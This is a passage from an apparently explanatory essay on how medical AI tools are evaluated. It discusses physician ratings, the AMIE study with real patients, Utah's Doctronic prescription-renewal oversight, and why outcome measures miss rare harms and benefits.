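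We also don't know whether the AI's advice affected anyone's care, because the physicians had to scroll down to see it. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care*, Caroline Goldzweig, a senior researcher on the study, calls this the major uncertainty. Zehavi Kugler of K Health told HCPLive (2025) that the study suggests AI help could be valuable even in simple cases. That may be true, but many of the physicians' lower scores were for departing from guidelines, such as prescribing an antibiotic for a viral infection. Most of those patients probably recovered, as most patients at Penda did.

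### A conversational AI with real patients

In simulated consultations, specialists rated AMIE's plans well above those of primary care physicians. AMIE did less well with real patients in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw their clinician. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw.

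Three internists rated both plans for each patient. A language model had first put the plans into the same format, and the internists could not clearly tell which was which (59% of guesses were correct, 95% CI 49% to 69%). Their ratings of the two sets of plans did not differ significantly for appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0), but they rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

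The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, and most of those surveyed had read AMIE's conversation beforehand. AMIE had only the chat, so it may have suggested tests that an examination made unnecessary. The result still fits the finding that AI plans cost about three times as much as physicians' plans. It also matters because patients are less likely to complete a plan that is impractical or expensive.

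Brodeur and colleagues also checked AMIE's diagnoses against the patients' records eight weeks later. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 of the 98 cases. However, in 52 cases no test had confirmed that diagnosis, often because the problem had gone away. The reference standard for those patients was a clinician's judgment, and the clinician may have read AMIE's suggestions before making it.

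### Expert review in Utah

Regulators have to decide how much expert review to require before they know much about outcomes. A pilot program in Utah lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe on its own. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%.

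Physician approval before a renewal is issued can protect the patient from a bad prescription, while later review mainly measures how often the system errs. Even if physicians find no serious errors in the first 250 renewals of a class, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they then reviewed a 10% sample, the system would have to issue another 2,500 renewals before they had checked 250 more. The 1.2% figure holds only if physicians catch every error, and they may miss some if seeing the AI's choice first anchors their judgment.

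A review of issued prescriptions can also miss patients whom the system wrongly turns away. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter describes asking Doctronic to renew a normally eligible drug and being transferred to a doctor instead. The transfer may have been correct, since the reporter had recently refilled the prescription, but a review of issued prescriptions would not show whether it was. A physician's approval of a renewal also does not show how the patient fared on the drug. Doctronic could find out by contacting patients a few months later.

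### What outcomes miss

Patient outcomes avoid some of the problems with ratings, but they can take a long time to appear. Treatment for high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, so a 14-day trial would not measure the benefit of an officer's decision to start it.

Judging care by an outcome can also reward bad care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been more satisfied when they were given medicine, even if they didn't need it. If Penda had judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere, it would have encouraged unnecessary prescriptions.

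Many outcomes also depend on expert opinion. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family physicians decided whether each event counted as a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original visit. The panel did not know which officers had the tool, but it knew that something had gone wrong, which can make the earlier care look worse. Deaths and hospital admissions leave less room for judgment, but they are rare. They affected 14 patients whose officers had the tool and 17 whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94.

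Very rare harms are even harder to detect. If the tool's advice killed one patient in 5,000, a trial with 4,693 patients in the AI group would have a 39% chance of including no such death. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the same risk would mean about 80 deaths.

Rare benefits are just as easy to miss. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the infant may need surgery. If Njeri had sent the infant home, the child might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded no treatment failure.

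Reviews of individual cases can find such events. During the first study, Penda's safety reports included one death in each group, and in both cases the tool had produced red alerts. The officer in the control group could not see the alerts, and nobody knows whether the officer in the AI group saw them. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the officers had seen and followed the alerts. But the reviewers already knew that the patients had died, and two cases are too few to estimate how many deaths the tool would prevent.
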